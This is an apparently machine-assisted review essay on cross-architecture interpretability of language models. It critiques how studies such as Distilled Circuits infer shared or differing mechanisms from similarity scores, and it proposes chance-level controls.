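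Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba 130M with Pythia 160M, a transformer, in *Towards Universality*. The two models have the same tokenizer, width and training text, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of architecture. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of both models, ran the models on a million tokens and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature that correlated with it most strongly.

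They also measured two reference levels, to separate the effect of architecture from the effects of random seeds:

| Comparison | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia with itself | Training of the autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Pythia with a second Pythia | The above, and the model's random seed | 0.76 |
| Pythia with Mamba | The above, and the architecture | 0.74 |

Replacing the transformer with Mamba lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. To check individual features, Wang and colleagues subtracted one correlation from the other:

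$$\Delta_i = \rho_i^{\text{Pythia, Mamba}} - \rho_i^{\text{Pythia, second Pythia}}$$

The difference was close to zero for more than 60 percent of Pythia's features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90 percent. By contrast, individual neurons had almost no counterparts in Mamba. Repeating the comparison with RWKV, another architecture without standard attention, gave similar but slightly lower results than those for Mamba.

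Two details make the match look somewhat better than it is. Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many possible matches in Mamba as in the second Pythia. The best matches were also mostly simple features, such as one active only on a particular token. Any two models can compute such a feature from the input alone. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, although this was also true between the two Pythias.

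Matching features tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia usually had its counterpart around layer 8 of Mamba. Pairing layers by relative depth would work well for these two models.

### The induction circuit in Mamba

Features show what information a model contains, but not how the model computes or uses it. Wang and colleagues therefore also traced how Mamba copies from repeated text, where A B … A should continue with B. They used path patching, a form of activation patching restricted to chosen connections. Mamba's circuit has three steps:

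1. At the token after B, the convolution in layer 17 combines information about A and B.
2. The layer writes the pair into its state.
3. At the second A, the layer uses A to retrieve B from the state, which raises B's logit.

The evidence for layer 17 is strong. Replacing its state with one from a sequence that had a different token in place of B lowered B's logit by 8 to 10. The same replacement lowered it by 0.7 to 2 in layer 20 and had little effect in most other layers.

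Transformers and Mamba follow the same broad steps for induction, but transformers store the pair at B's own position, while Mamba stores it one token later. Replacing the input to the state in Mamba's layer 17 at the token after B lowered the logit by 9 to 17, while replacing it at B had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues call this the "off-by-one" pattern. They also found it in indirect object identification but don't know why it develops.

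Comparing vectors position by position could miss this similarity. Comparing components could also miss it, because one Mamba layer combines tasks that a transformer divides between two heads in different layers. The small masked diffusion models discussed earlier also copy by these broad steps, so copying is probably the best example of an algorithm that different architectures share. However, *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found substantial differences between architectures on synthetic retrieval tasks, which measures of behaviour alone had missed.

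### Similar activations with different functions

A second study of Mamba seems to contradict the first. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, compared Mamba 130M with the smallest GPT-2. They reported an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and found that only 5 percent of features could transfer between the models.

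The average correlation of 0.74 in *Towards Universality* doesn't conflict with a functional similarity of 0.23, because the correlations measure only when features are active, not how the models use them. Suppose two models each have a feature that is active on the same numerals. One model might use its feature to promote the next numeral, and the other to avoid repeating the last one. The activations would match, but swapping the features would give wrong answers.

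The figure of 0.23 is hard to interpret further because Mohan and colleagues do not define the two measures where they report them. They also give no chance level or comparison between seeds. Their GPT-2 was trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, while Mamba was trained on the Pile, so the difference in function could come from the training text as well as the architecture.

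One of their ablation experiments does suggest a functional difference. They ablated parts of each model's activations that they had linked to factual knowledge, then tested nine kinds of fact. Mamba's perplexity rose for all nine (from 40 to 231 for capital cities, for example), while GPT-2's fell for seven. Mamba may concentrate factual knowledge in fewer places, or the method, which was designed for Mamba, may have selected the wrong parts of GPT-2.

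### Transformers and recurrent networks on small tasks

Training small models from scratch allows more controlled comparisons. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, a 2026 workshop paper, compared two-layer transformers with two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs. All had similar capacity and learned the same five tasks, which covered modular arithmetic, formal languages and retrieving paired items. The researchers averaged CKA between architectures over eight seeds and compared it with the similarity between seeds of the same architecture.

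The two recurrent architectures, the LSTM and the GRU, were consistently more similar to each other than to the transformer. The gap was especially clear on a task with nested brackets of two types, where a network must track which brackets are still open. On a normalised index of convergence, the LSTM and GRU scored 0.90 with each other, while the transformer scored between 0.55 and 0.68 with them.

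The transformers were also much worse at the tasks under the training procedure used, so some of this gap may reflect worse performance rather than a different method. Performance matters less in interpreting the opposite result, that CKA between architectures remained moderate even when every model performed near chance. Models that have not learned a task can't share a solution to it, so their similarity must come from something else, such as the structure of the inputs or a shared but unsuccessful shortcut.

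### Shared concepts in different layers

Autoregressive transformers can also differ from one another in where they process the same information. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two models trained on code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as loops and import statements.

For each concept, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used a keyword in its normal role and 50 that used it elsewhere, such as in a comment. A unit of an MLP's output counted as active if its absolute value was above 0.5. With $A$ as the set of units active for the concept and $B$ as the set active for the misplaced keyword, the measure was:

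$$\text{concept fraction} = \frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

The concept fraction is the share of a concept's active units that respond to its role in the code and not just to the word. Concepts ranked similarly by this measure in Qwen and DeepSeek, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the fractions peaked in layers that were far apart, around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust in Qwen, and at layers 6 to 7 for both languages in DeepSeek. Wilam gives the gap as 12 to 13 layers for both languages, but the Rust figures imply 10 to 11.

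A displacement like this can greatly lower a layer-by-layer score. Suppose two ten-layer models go through the same three stages at different speeds, and that CKA is 0.9 between layers at the same stage and 0.3 otherwise:

| Layers | First model | Second model | CKA at equal depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Identifies tokens | Identifies tokens | 0.9 |
| 3–4 | Detects concepts | Identifies tokens | 0.3 |
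| 5–6 | Prepares the prediction | Identifies tokens | 0.3 |
| 7–8 | Prepares the prediction | Detects concepts | 0.3 |
| 9–10 | Prepares the prediction | Prepares the prediction | 0.9 |

The average is 0.54, although every layer has a counterpart in the other model with a CKA of 0.9. Matching layers by relative depth wouldn't solve the problem for the code models either, because the peak for Python is about two thirds of the way through Qwen but a fifth of the way through DeepSeek. A grid of all layer pairs would show the displacement as a band of high scores away from the diagonal.

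However, the size of the gap depends partly on the measure. More units exceed a fixed threshold of 0.5 in layers with larger activations, and nearly all units exceeded it in Qwen's late layers. Linear probes also distinguished the two kinds of Python prompt with at least 97.6 percent accuracy in every layer of Qwen, so the information is available throughout the model. The peak shows only where the strongly active units are most specific to the concept.

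The agreement between the models is also limited. A rank correlation of 0.64 leaves more than half of the variation in the rankings unexplained, and similar rankings don't show that the units have the same function. Wilam ran ablations only for Python in Qwen. The ablations gave clear support for the units' role in four of the seven concepts listed, weak support in two and none in one.

### Comparing numbers in six models

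Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, 2026) studied a simple numerical task with prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They tested six autoregressive transformers, all at least 98 percent accurate. In Qwen2.5 3B, patching revealed two important heads in layer 24. Both receive information from a head in layer 20. One contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other to a neuron that promotes "No".

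The researchers then looked for the first layer at which the prompts separate by answer along the two largest principal components. They also patched individual heads. A patching score of 1 means that one head restores the whole effect of the original prompt:

| Model | Layers | First layer whose input separates the answers | Highest head score | Second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 25 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
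| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 18 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 23 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 13 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 18 (partial) | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In all four Qwen models, the answers separate about two thirds of the way through, immediately after the layer with the strongest head. In Llama and Gemma, they separate about 40 percent of the way through, before the strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues concluded that a few heads produce the comparison in the Qwen models, while many components contribute to it in Llama and Gemma.

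The patching scores support this conclusion for Gemma but not clearly for Llama. Llama's strongest head scores about as high as Qwen2.5 7B's and stands out more from the next-best head in its own model. The contrast between Qwen and Llama therefore depends mainly on the principal components. These show only the directions of greatest variation, so the answer could already be present in the Qwen models' earlier layers along a direction with less variation. Linear probes would test this better.

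In all six models, patching had an effect at the first digit of each number, which usually decides the comparison. The models could therefore share the strategy of comparing leading digits but carry it out in different layers and with different numbers of heads. If so, independent models can have different circuits for a numerical task even if they use the same attention mask.

### Attention patterns and causal importance

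Comparisons of circuits often identify heads by what they attend to. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether such heads actually matter. The study covered Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. For each of four tasks, Xu selected the five heads that best fit the expected attention pattern, ablated them and did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the result for random heads in brackets:

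| Task | Expected pattern | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Attends to the right name | +7 (+3) | −17 (−10) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Greater-than | Attends to the starting year | −69 (0) | −1 (0) | −5 (0) |
| Successor | Attends to the latest item | −38 (−21) | −81 (−58) | −2 (−21) |
| Matching people to cities | Attends to the right city | +37 (−8) | −27 (+6) | −9 (−6) |

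Heads with the attention pattern expected for the task were essential in some models and irrelevant or even harmful in others. On indirect object identification, ablating the name-attending heads slightly improved Pythia's performance, while ablating a group of previous-token heads lowered its accuracy by 82 points. Earlier layers seem to have computed the answer before the name-attending heads run. An attention pattern shows where a head gets information from, but not whether the model depends on the head's output.

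In the city task, Pythia's accuracy rose from 49 to 86 percent when Xu ablated the five selected heads. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the text and were selected because they also attended, more weakly, to the right city. Ablating each head separately showed that all five had been making the model worse at the task.

The successor task, which includes days, months and numbers, is the closest to the number sequences in *Distilled Circuits*. In OLMo, all five selected heads were in the first layer, where ablating almost any five heads does serious damage. In OLMoE, ablating the selected heads had little effect, but ablating the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 58 points. These results are a reason for caution about the roles that Haskins and Adams gave to heads in BERT, since they assigned most of them from attention patterns.

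Previous-token heads had the largest effect of any group of heads in five of the twelve combinations of task and model, including the city task in both OLMo (−32 points) and OLMoE (−38). Xu emphasises that no two combinations matched in both their most important group and the size of its effect, but effect sizes will almost always differ somewhat. The three models may therefore build different circuits from some of the same parts.

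### High similarity without shared reasoning

A high similarity score is not enough to infer that two models use the same method. *Convergence Without Understanding* tested 14 autoregressive models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Average similarity (CKA) was 0.90 on the questions most models got wrong and 0.83 on the questions most models got right. Pairs of models also had a higher CKA on questions they answered differently (0.95) than on questions they answered alike (0.91).

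These absolute values are hard to judge because they come from biased CKA on about 200 questions. Unrelated Gaussian data as wide as Qwen2.5 7B would score 0.95 by chance. Real activations vary in fewer directions, which lowers that chance level by an unknown amount. The difference between hard and easy questions is more credible because it also appears in neighbour overlap (0.65 and 0.58), which doesn't rise with width.

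Untrained models were more similar than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.86 compared with 0.61. Neighbour overlap again showed the same pattern, at 0.59 and 0.44, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result. Questions that share many words are probably close together even in a network with random weights. Training then moves the models apart as each learns to process the text differently.

The study also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA was 0.88 before this point and 0.27 after it. Usama and Chang, who ran the study, interpret this as agreement about the input followed by different reasoning. But late layers also prepare the next token, so CKA could be low there even if two models reason the same way but begin their answers with different words. Neither score establishes whether the models reason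 the same way.

A more direct test used information the models shared. A probe trained to predict one model's correct answers from its activations was 66 percent accurate on other models. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been 63 percent accurate, so the shared signal was weak. Removing it changed only 1.5 percent of answers in the first test and 5.5 percent in a broader one. Two models can therefore contain the same information about a task without depending on it for their answers.

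Mathematics was an exception, with higher CKA on problems that most models solved (0.89) than on problems that most failed (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models have to resemble each other. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and haven't tested it. If they are right, the similarity between two models on number sequences should depend heavily on whether both can do the task.

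## What the low score between GPT-2 and DistilBERT can and cannot show

Independent models often carry out similar steps in different layers and heads, even when they have the same attention mask. Unsurprisingly, then, GPT-2 and DistilBERT have a lower alignment score than any of the teacher-student pairs in the same study. Haskins and Adams attribute the low score to the difference between autoregressive and bidirectional attention and to the fact that neither model learned from the other. How far the score supports this explanation depends on how the score was calculated.

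### How the alignment score works

The first step is to measure each component's influence on the task. Haskins and Adams ablate every attention head and MLP in turn, record how much the logit difference $\Delta\ell$ changes, and divide by the largest change in that model:

$$I(c) = \frac{\left|\Delta\ell - \Delta\ell_{\text{without } c}\right|}{\max_{c'}\left|\Delta\ell - \Delta\ell_{\text{without } c'}\right|}$$

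The most influential component in each model therefore has an influence of 1.

Next, they match each component of the first model with the most similar component of the second. For two heads, similarity is the cosine between their mean activation matrices over all prompts. For two MLPs, it is the average cosine between the three main directions in which their activations vary.

The alignment score averages the similarities $S_i$ over the set $M$ of matched pairs, after reducing each one according to the difference in influence:

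$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} S_i\left(1 - \left|I_i - I'_i\right|\right)$$

Here $I_i$ and $I'_i$ are the influences of the two components in pair $i$. The table applies this to two imaginary models with three matched heads. The second and third columns give the change in logit difference after ablation:

| Pair | Change, first model | Change, second model | Influences | Similarity | Contribution |
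|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1 and 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 |

The score is (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.90)/3, or 0.47. Pair C contributes almost two thirds of the total, although neither of its heads affects the task. Haskins and Adams intended the score to focus on functionally important components, but the formula counts every matched pair equally. GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLPs, and its circuit for number sequences contains only 28 to 30 of them. More than 80 percent of the terms in its score therefore come from components outside the circuit.

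### The reported scores

The table gives the main scores, along with each model's logit difference on a sample of 100 prompts:

| Task | Pair | Alignment score | Logit differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 0.978 | 3.54 and 3.91 |
| Number sequences | GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | 0.945 | 6.11 and 3.75 |
| Number sequences | BERT and DistilBERT | 0.887 | 1.17 and 0.49 |
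| Number sequences | GPT-2 and DistilBERT | 0.765 | 6.11 and 0.49 |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | 0.918 | 3.26 and −0.29 |

These scores are from the version Haskins and Adams published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. In the first version, from 2025, GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.725. This pair had the lowest score in both versions.

To check that the similarity score responds to damage, Haskins and Adams added random noise to DistilGPT2's activations on number sequences. They raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 2 in small steps, with five random seeds at each step. DistilGPT2's score with GPT-2 fell quickly at first and then levelled off near 0.2. They suggest that leftover structure in the activations keeps the score from reaching zero.

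### The argument from the low score

Haskins and Adams describe the score of 0.765 as consistent with the two models' different architectures and the lack of a teacher-student link, which they expect to produce different implementations of the task. For the score to be good evidence of this, four things would have to be true:

1. Both models can do the task.
2. The score compares parts of the two models that are comparable.
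3. A score of 0.765 is low on a scale with a known chance level and ceiling.
4. The low score comes from the architecture and the missing teacher-student link, and not from other differences between the models.

If all four held, we could reasonably conclude that GPT-2 and DistilBERT use different internal mechanisms to continue number sequences, and that the difference comes from their architecture and separate training.

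### Whether DistilBERT can do the task

GPT-2 can clearly do the task, with a logit difference of about 6.1, but DistilBERT barely can. The main results imply a logit difference of about −0.17 for DistilBERT, so it gives the wrong numeral a slightly higher probability than the right one. On the sample of 100 prompts, its logit difference was 0.49, which makes the right numeral about 1.6 times as probable as the wrong one.

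The alignment score doesn't reflect this weakness because it divides each model's changes by the largest change in that model. As a result, a small change in DistilBERT can count as much as a change several times larger in GPT-2. When a model's logit difference is close to zero, the influences may also be mostly noise, but one component will still have an influence of 1.

Haskins and Adams could reply that they designed the score to measure something other than performance, and that a model that can't continue a sequence does differ internally from one that can. This is true, but the low score would then mean that DistilBERT lacks a working method, and we would learn little from it about how a successful bidirectional model does the task.

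Poor performance doesn't always lower the score, however. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 had a similarity score of 0.918 on indirect object identification, although DistilGPT2 fails at the task. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) found that DistilGPT2 ranked the right name above the other one in only 35.2 percent of their prompts, compared with 94.8 percent for GPT-2. Random guessing would get 50 percent.

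GPT-2's circuit for this task includes 19 heads in layers 6 to 11, which DistilGPT2 doesn't have. Some of these are name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the final position. Faumi and Sumanathilaka searched DistilGPT2 for other heads that had come to do this. Some candidates' attention patterns correlated with those of GPT-2's name movers at up to 0.78, but none attended selectively to the right name.

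DistilGPT2 did much better on the greater-than task, where its accuracy was 87.3 percent and GPT-2's was 94.0 percent. A head in DistilGPT2's layer 4 seems to have taken over the comparison of years that a head in layer 9 does in GPT-2, and the two heads' attention patterns had an average correlation of about 0.95. The two models therefore seem to share an important part of a circuit on the greater-than task but not on indirect object identification. A reader could not tell from an alignment score of 0.918 that the circuit for indirect object identification has collapsed.

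In the 2025 version of *Distilled Circuits*, GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 had a similarity score of 0.944 on trivia questions that neither could answer. Haskins and Adams suggest that both models fall back on the same general-purpose circuits when they fail. Since two models that fail a task can still score this high, DistilBERT's weakness on number sequences may not be the main reason for its low score with GPT-2.

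Indirect object identification would be a better test for GPT-2 and DistilBERT. Both models can do the task, so a low similarity score would be harder to attribute to a difference in ability. Haskins and Adams already have both models and the prompts, but they don't report a score for this pair on the task.

### What the score compares

Cosines between two models' activations are meaningful only if the models share coordinates, as a teacher and its student may. According to Faumi and Sumanathilaka, DistilGPT2 was initialized from every other layer of GPT-2, so a given activation column probably still has a related role in both models. GPT-2 and DistilBERT have no such connection, so cosines between their components' raw outputs should be low.

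The score of 0.765 is too high for a comparison of this kind. The influence factor is never above 1, so the alignment score can't exceed the average similarity of the matched pairs unless some similarities are negative. That is unlikely, because each similarity is the highest among many candidates. GPT-2's components must therefore have had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.765 with their matches in DistilBERT.

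If the two models' coordinates were unrelated, the scores would be much lower. Each head in these models computes 64 numbers per token before the output matrix. The cosine between two random lists of 64 numbers has a standard deviation of 0.125, so the best of DistilBERT's 72 heads would reach about 0.3 by chance. For MLPs, whose outputs have 768 columns, the best match would probably be below 0.1. If GPT-2's 12 MLPs scored that low, its 144 heads would have to average above 0.82 to produce the overall score.

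The heads' "activation matrices" are most likely attention patterns, which are tables of how much each token attends to every other token. Haskins and Adams don't specify this when they describe the score, but they use "activation" for attention weights elsewhere in the paper. The rows and columns of an attention pattern are positions in the prompt, which two models can share without sharing any weights. If so, Haskins and Adams have a good answer to the problem of coordinates, at least for heads and for prompts that both tokenizers split the same way.

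Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated attention patterns have a positive cosine. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. Real attention weights are distributed differently, so their chance level could be higher or lower. Two heads that both put nearly all their attention on the first token would score close to 1, however they distribute the rest.

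The causal mask has the opposite effect. Suppose a head in GPT-2 spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can draw on, and a head in DistilBERT does the same. For a prompt of 20 tokens, the cosine between their patterns is:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{20}}} \approx 0.53$$

Both heads average over all the positions they can attend to. The cosine is low because almost half of the DistilBERT head's weights are at positions where the mask forces GPT-2's weights to be zero. In this case the architecture would cause the lower score, but only because the two masks differ, which was already known. DistilBERT could still have heads that attend mostly to the left and so match GPT-2's better.

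Heads with similar attention patterns can also have different functions, as the candidate name-mover heads in DistilGPT2 show. Comparing what heads compute requires a measure that doesn't depend on the models' coordinates. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) uses a transformation-invariant measure to compare the representations of paired heads in models of different sizes, as part of training a student to reproduce parts of its teacher's circuit.

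### Whether 0.765 is a low score

GPT-2 and DistilBERT score lower than the three teacher-student pairs, but Haskins and Adams report no baseline score for two unrelated or untrained models. The floor of 0.2 in the noise test can't serve as that baseline because it was measured after noise had swamped the activations of one student model. Two unrelated trained models would both have orderly activations, so their attention patterns could easily score above 0.2.

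The missing chance level makes a large difference. If the ceiling is 0.945, the score between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, and unrelated models score 0.2, then 0.765 is 76 percent of the way from chance to the ceiling. That would suggest that GPT-2 and DistilBERT have a great deal in common. If unrelated models score 0.7, it is only 27 percent of the way, which would suggest that they have rather little in common. The ceiling is also uncertain without a second training run of each model.

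The score also varies with the sample and the method. Haskins and Adams tested nine versions of it on 100 prompts, including these four:

| Influence divided by | Matching | GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | BERT and DistilBERT | Llama and Minitron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change (standard) | Most similar component (standard) | 0.865 | 0.809 | 0.938 |
| Largest change | One-to-one | 0.893 | 0.835 | 0.943 |
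| Largest change | Weighted average of the five most similar | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.905 |
| Sum of all changes | Most similar component | 0.937 | 0.831 | 0.966 |

With the standard choices, GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.865 on this sample, down from 0.945 in the main results. BERT and DistilBERT scored 0.809, down from 0.887. These drops of about 0.08 are nearly half the 0.18 gap between the main score for GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 and the main score for GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which was 0.765. In one version, BERT and its own student, DistilBERT, scored 0.756, slightly below that 0.765.

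Haskins and Adams point out that all nine versions rank the three pairs in the same order, with Llama first and BERT last. This is good evidence that the ranking of these pairs doesn't depend on small choices in the method. But the test didn't include the GPT-2 and DistilBERT pair, so it can't show how stable that pair's score is or whether it would always come last.

In the table, the influences also seem to have little effect on the score. Dividing by the sum of all changes makes them tiny, typically around 0.01, so their differences hardly lower the score. It stays close to the plain average similarity, about 0.94 for the GPT-2 pair and 0.83 for the BERT pair. With the standard method, differences in influence lower these values by only about 0.07 and 0.02.

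Haskins and Adams attribute the Llama pair's high score partly to the two models distributing influence similarly. But Llama's lead over BERT is about 0.13 with the standard method and 0.14 when influence barely counts toward the score, so the lead seems to come almost entirely from the cosines. If the same holds for GPT-2 and DistilBERT, their score of 0.765 mainly reflects how similar their components look, and only slightly reflects how much each component matters for number sequences.

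The choice of which layers to match can have a large effect on other measures too. Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2 using unbiased CKA on 1,000 short stories. The average was 0.92 when they matched layers by relative depth, but 0.75 when they matched layers with the same number. With same-number matching, layer 5 scored only 0.31, and this layer is DistilGPT2's last but less than halfway through GPT-2. Matching DistilGPT2's layer 5 with GPT-2's last layer raised the CKA to 0.79.

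### Whether architecture is the cause

Even if 0.765 is a low score, the study can't separate its two proposed causes. The table sorts the number-sequence scores by these causes:

| | Teacher and student | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of attention | 0.978, 0.945 and 0.887 | No score reported |
| Different kinds of attention | No score reported | 0.765 |

GPT-2 and DistilBERT are the only pair with different kinds of attention, but they are also the only pair without a teacher-student link. If two independent autoregressive models also scored about 0.77, the lack of that link would be enough to explain the low score. If they scored 0.94, DistilBERT's bidirectional attention would be a much better explanation, though still not the only one.

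GPT-2 and DistilBERT also differ in training text, tokenizer and depth, and only DistilBERT is distilled. Haskins and Adams could remove some of these differences by comparing models they already have: GPT-2 with BERT, which both have 12 layers and are not distilled, and DistilGPT2 with DistilBERT, which both have 6 layers and are distilled. If these two pairs scored much higher than 0.765, the difference in depth or distillation is probably lowering the score between GPT-2 and DistilBERT. Training text and tokenizer would still differ within each pair, so separating their effects from those of attention and training objective would require models such as the Ettin pairs.

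Haskins and Adams say only that the low score is "consistent with" the difference in architecture, and they don't claim to have isolated its effect. The score is also consistent with the other explanations.

In the 2025 version, Haskins and Adams also argue that the drop in score between different architectures demonstrates that the measure works for many kinds of model. This argument assumes that GPT-2 and DistilBERT use different mechanisms, so the score can't also serve as independent evidence that they do. Researchers could avoid this circularity by first testing the measure on pairs with known similarities, such as small models built to use the same or different algorithms.

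### The low similarity between MDLM and SEDD

A second published comparison shows that a low score can come from the choice of coordinates alone. MDLM and SEDD are small diffusion language models that recover damaged text using context on both sides. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) compared the two models' sparse-autoencoder features and concluded that the training objective shapes these features more than the architecture.

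MDLM and SEDD are well matched. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) used the same small design for both, with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, a width of 768 and GPT-2's tokenizer. Both were trained on OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data. They differ mainly in their loss. MDLM is trained on a weighted version of BERT's loss, while SEDD is trained to estimate how much more or less probable a text would become if one token changed. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024), which introduced MDLM, reports similar perplexities for the two on held-out web text, at most 23.2 for MDLM and 24.1 for SEDD.

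For both MDLM and SEDD, Zhou and colleagues selected the 50 features that best distinguished texts by sentiment, topic or formality. Each feature has a direction, the list of 768 numbers it adds to the activations. Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine between every MDLM direction and every SEDD direction, then kept the highest cosine for each MDLM feature. The average of these was between 0.079 and 0.085, and the highest for any pair was 0.125.

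They considered this comparison valid because both models have the same width and general architecture. But equal width does not give two models shared coordinates. Their columns might still be related after training if the models had started from the same weights, but *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (2023), which introduced SEDD, and the MDLM paper describe separate training runs, and their training details show no sign of shared starting weights.

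The results are almost exactly what unrelated coordinates would produce. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Zhou and colleagues compared their averages with this value and suggested that a little shared structure might explain the excess. But 0.036 applies to a single pair, and they took the best of 50. The best of 50 random values is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean:

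$$2.25 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.081$$

The highest of the 2,500 cosines should be about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.127. Both figures nearly match the reported ones. Two MDLM models trained from different random seeds would probably get about the same score, as would MDLM and a copy of itself with the columns reordered. A score at chance level is therefore not evidence that the loss made the features different.

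Zhou and colleagues found higher similarity between MDLM and two larger masked diffusion models trained with the same type of loss. The best matches averaged 0.23 with Dream and 0.15 with LLaDA. These models are wider than MDLM, so they couldn't compare directions column by column. They converted each direction into scores for the roughly 42,000 tokens in both vocabularies and compared those scores.

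A vocabulary gives the models shared coordinates, because the same token has the same spelling in both. The higher values may therefore come from the better comparison method rather than the shared loss. Since MDLM and SEDD both have GPT-2's vocabulary, the researchers could use the same method on them. If their similarity rose to around 0.2, the apparent effect of the loss would largely disappear.

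The vocabulary method also needs its own chance level. Zhou and colleagues report that the average similarity over all 2,500 pairs is close to zero, but the highest of 50 values can be well above that average if the values vary widely. Similarities between token scores could vary more than similarities between random directions, since many features may raise or lower the same common tokens.

Their steering experiments give better evidence that MDLM and SEDD differ, because they don't compare coordinates across models. Steering means adding feature directions to the activations while the model writes, for example to make the text more positive. In MDLM, steering could change the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points in layers 5 to 7 and by 62 in layers 8 to 10. In SEDD, it could change the share by 39 points in the earlier layers and 91 in the later ones. Steering therefore seems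 to work best in different layers in the two models. The loss is a plausible cause, but with only one training run of each model, the random seed could also have contributed.

Chance alone would produce the near-zero cosines between MDLM and SEDD. The low score between GPT-2 and DistilBERT, 0.765, is still too high to come from unrelated coordinates, but its chance level is unknown.

### Controls for each explanation

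The table lists possible explanations for a low score between an autoregressive and a bidirectional model, with a control to test each one. Several can be true at once.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One model can't do the task | Use only prompts that both models solve, or a task on which they are equally good | The score rises |
| The models have different coordinates | Reorder one model's columns without changing its outputs, then compare it with the original | The score falls well below 1 |
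| The mask changes the attention patterns | Compare what the heads compute, using a measure that ignores rotation | The score rises compared with other pairs |
| The models prepare the answer at different positions | Match GPT-2's last token with DistilBERT's blank | The score rises |
| The score is near chance level | Compare untrained models, and shuffle the prompts for one trained model | These scores are about as high |
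| Even near-identical models score low | Compare two training runs of the same model | This score is about as low |
| Components outside the circuit dominate the score | Include only components that affect the task | The score rises |
| The models differ in depth | Compare GPT-2 with BERT, and DistilGPT2 with DistilBERT | These pairs score higher |
| The models trained separately | Compare two independent autoregressive models | They score about as low |
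| The models differ in training text or tokenizer | Compare the two models in an Ettin pair | They score higher |
| The models use different mechanisms | Apply the other controls, then exchange task information between the models | The score stays low and the exchanges fail, although they work between two runs of the same model |
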